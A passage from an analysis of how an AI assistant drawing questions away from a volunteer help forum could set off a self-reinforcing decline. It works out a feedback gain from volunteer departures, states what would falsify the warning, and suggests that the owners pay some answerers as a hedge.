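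- When questions fall by 10 per cent, 12 per cent of the volunteers leave. When 10 per cent of the volunteers leave, questions fall by 9 per cent because answers take longer.
- Once the assistant has taken 40 per cent of the questions, the forum will keep shrinking, and it will not recover within two years even if the assistant becomes as expensive as a repair manual.
- If questions return to 900 a week within six months of such a price rise, the warning was wrong.

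The third item gives the feedback gain, g. A 10 per cent fall in questions drives away 12 per cent of the volunteers, which reduces questions by a further 10.8 per cent, so g is 1.08 and each round of decline is slightly larger than the last. If the same fall drove away only 8 per cent of the volunteers, g would be 0.72 and the decline would level off by itself. The warning therefore depends on whether g is above 1, and the forum's owners could estimate g from their own records of what happened after earlier drops in traffic.

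In response to the warning, the owners could pay a few people to answer questions, so that answers would slow less as traffic fell. They could stop paying them if the volunteers stayed.
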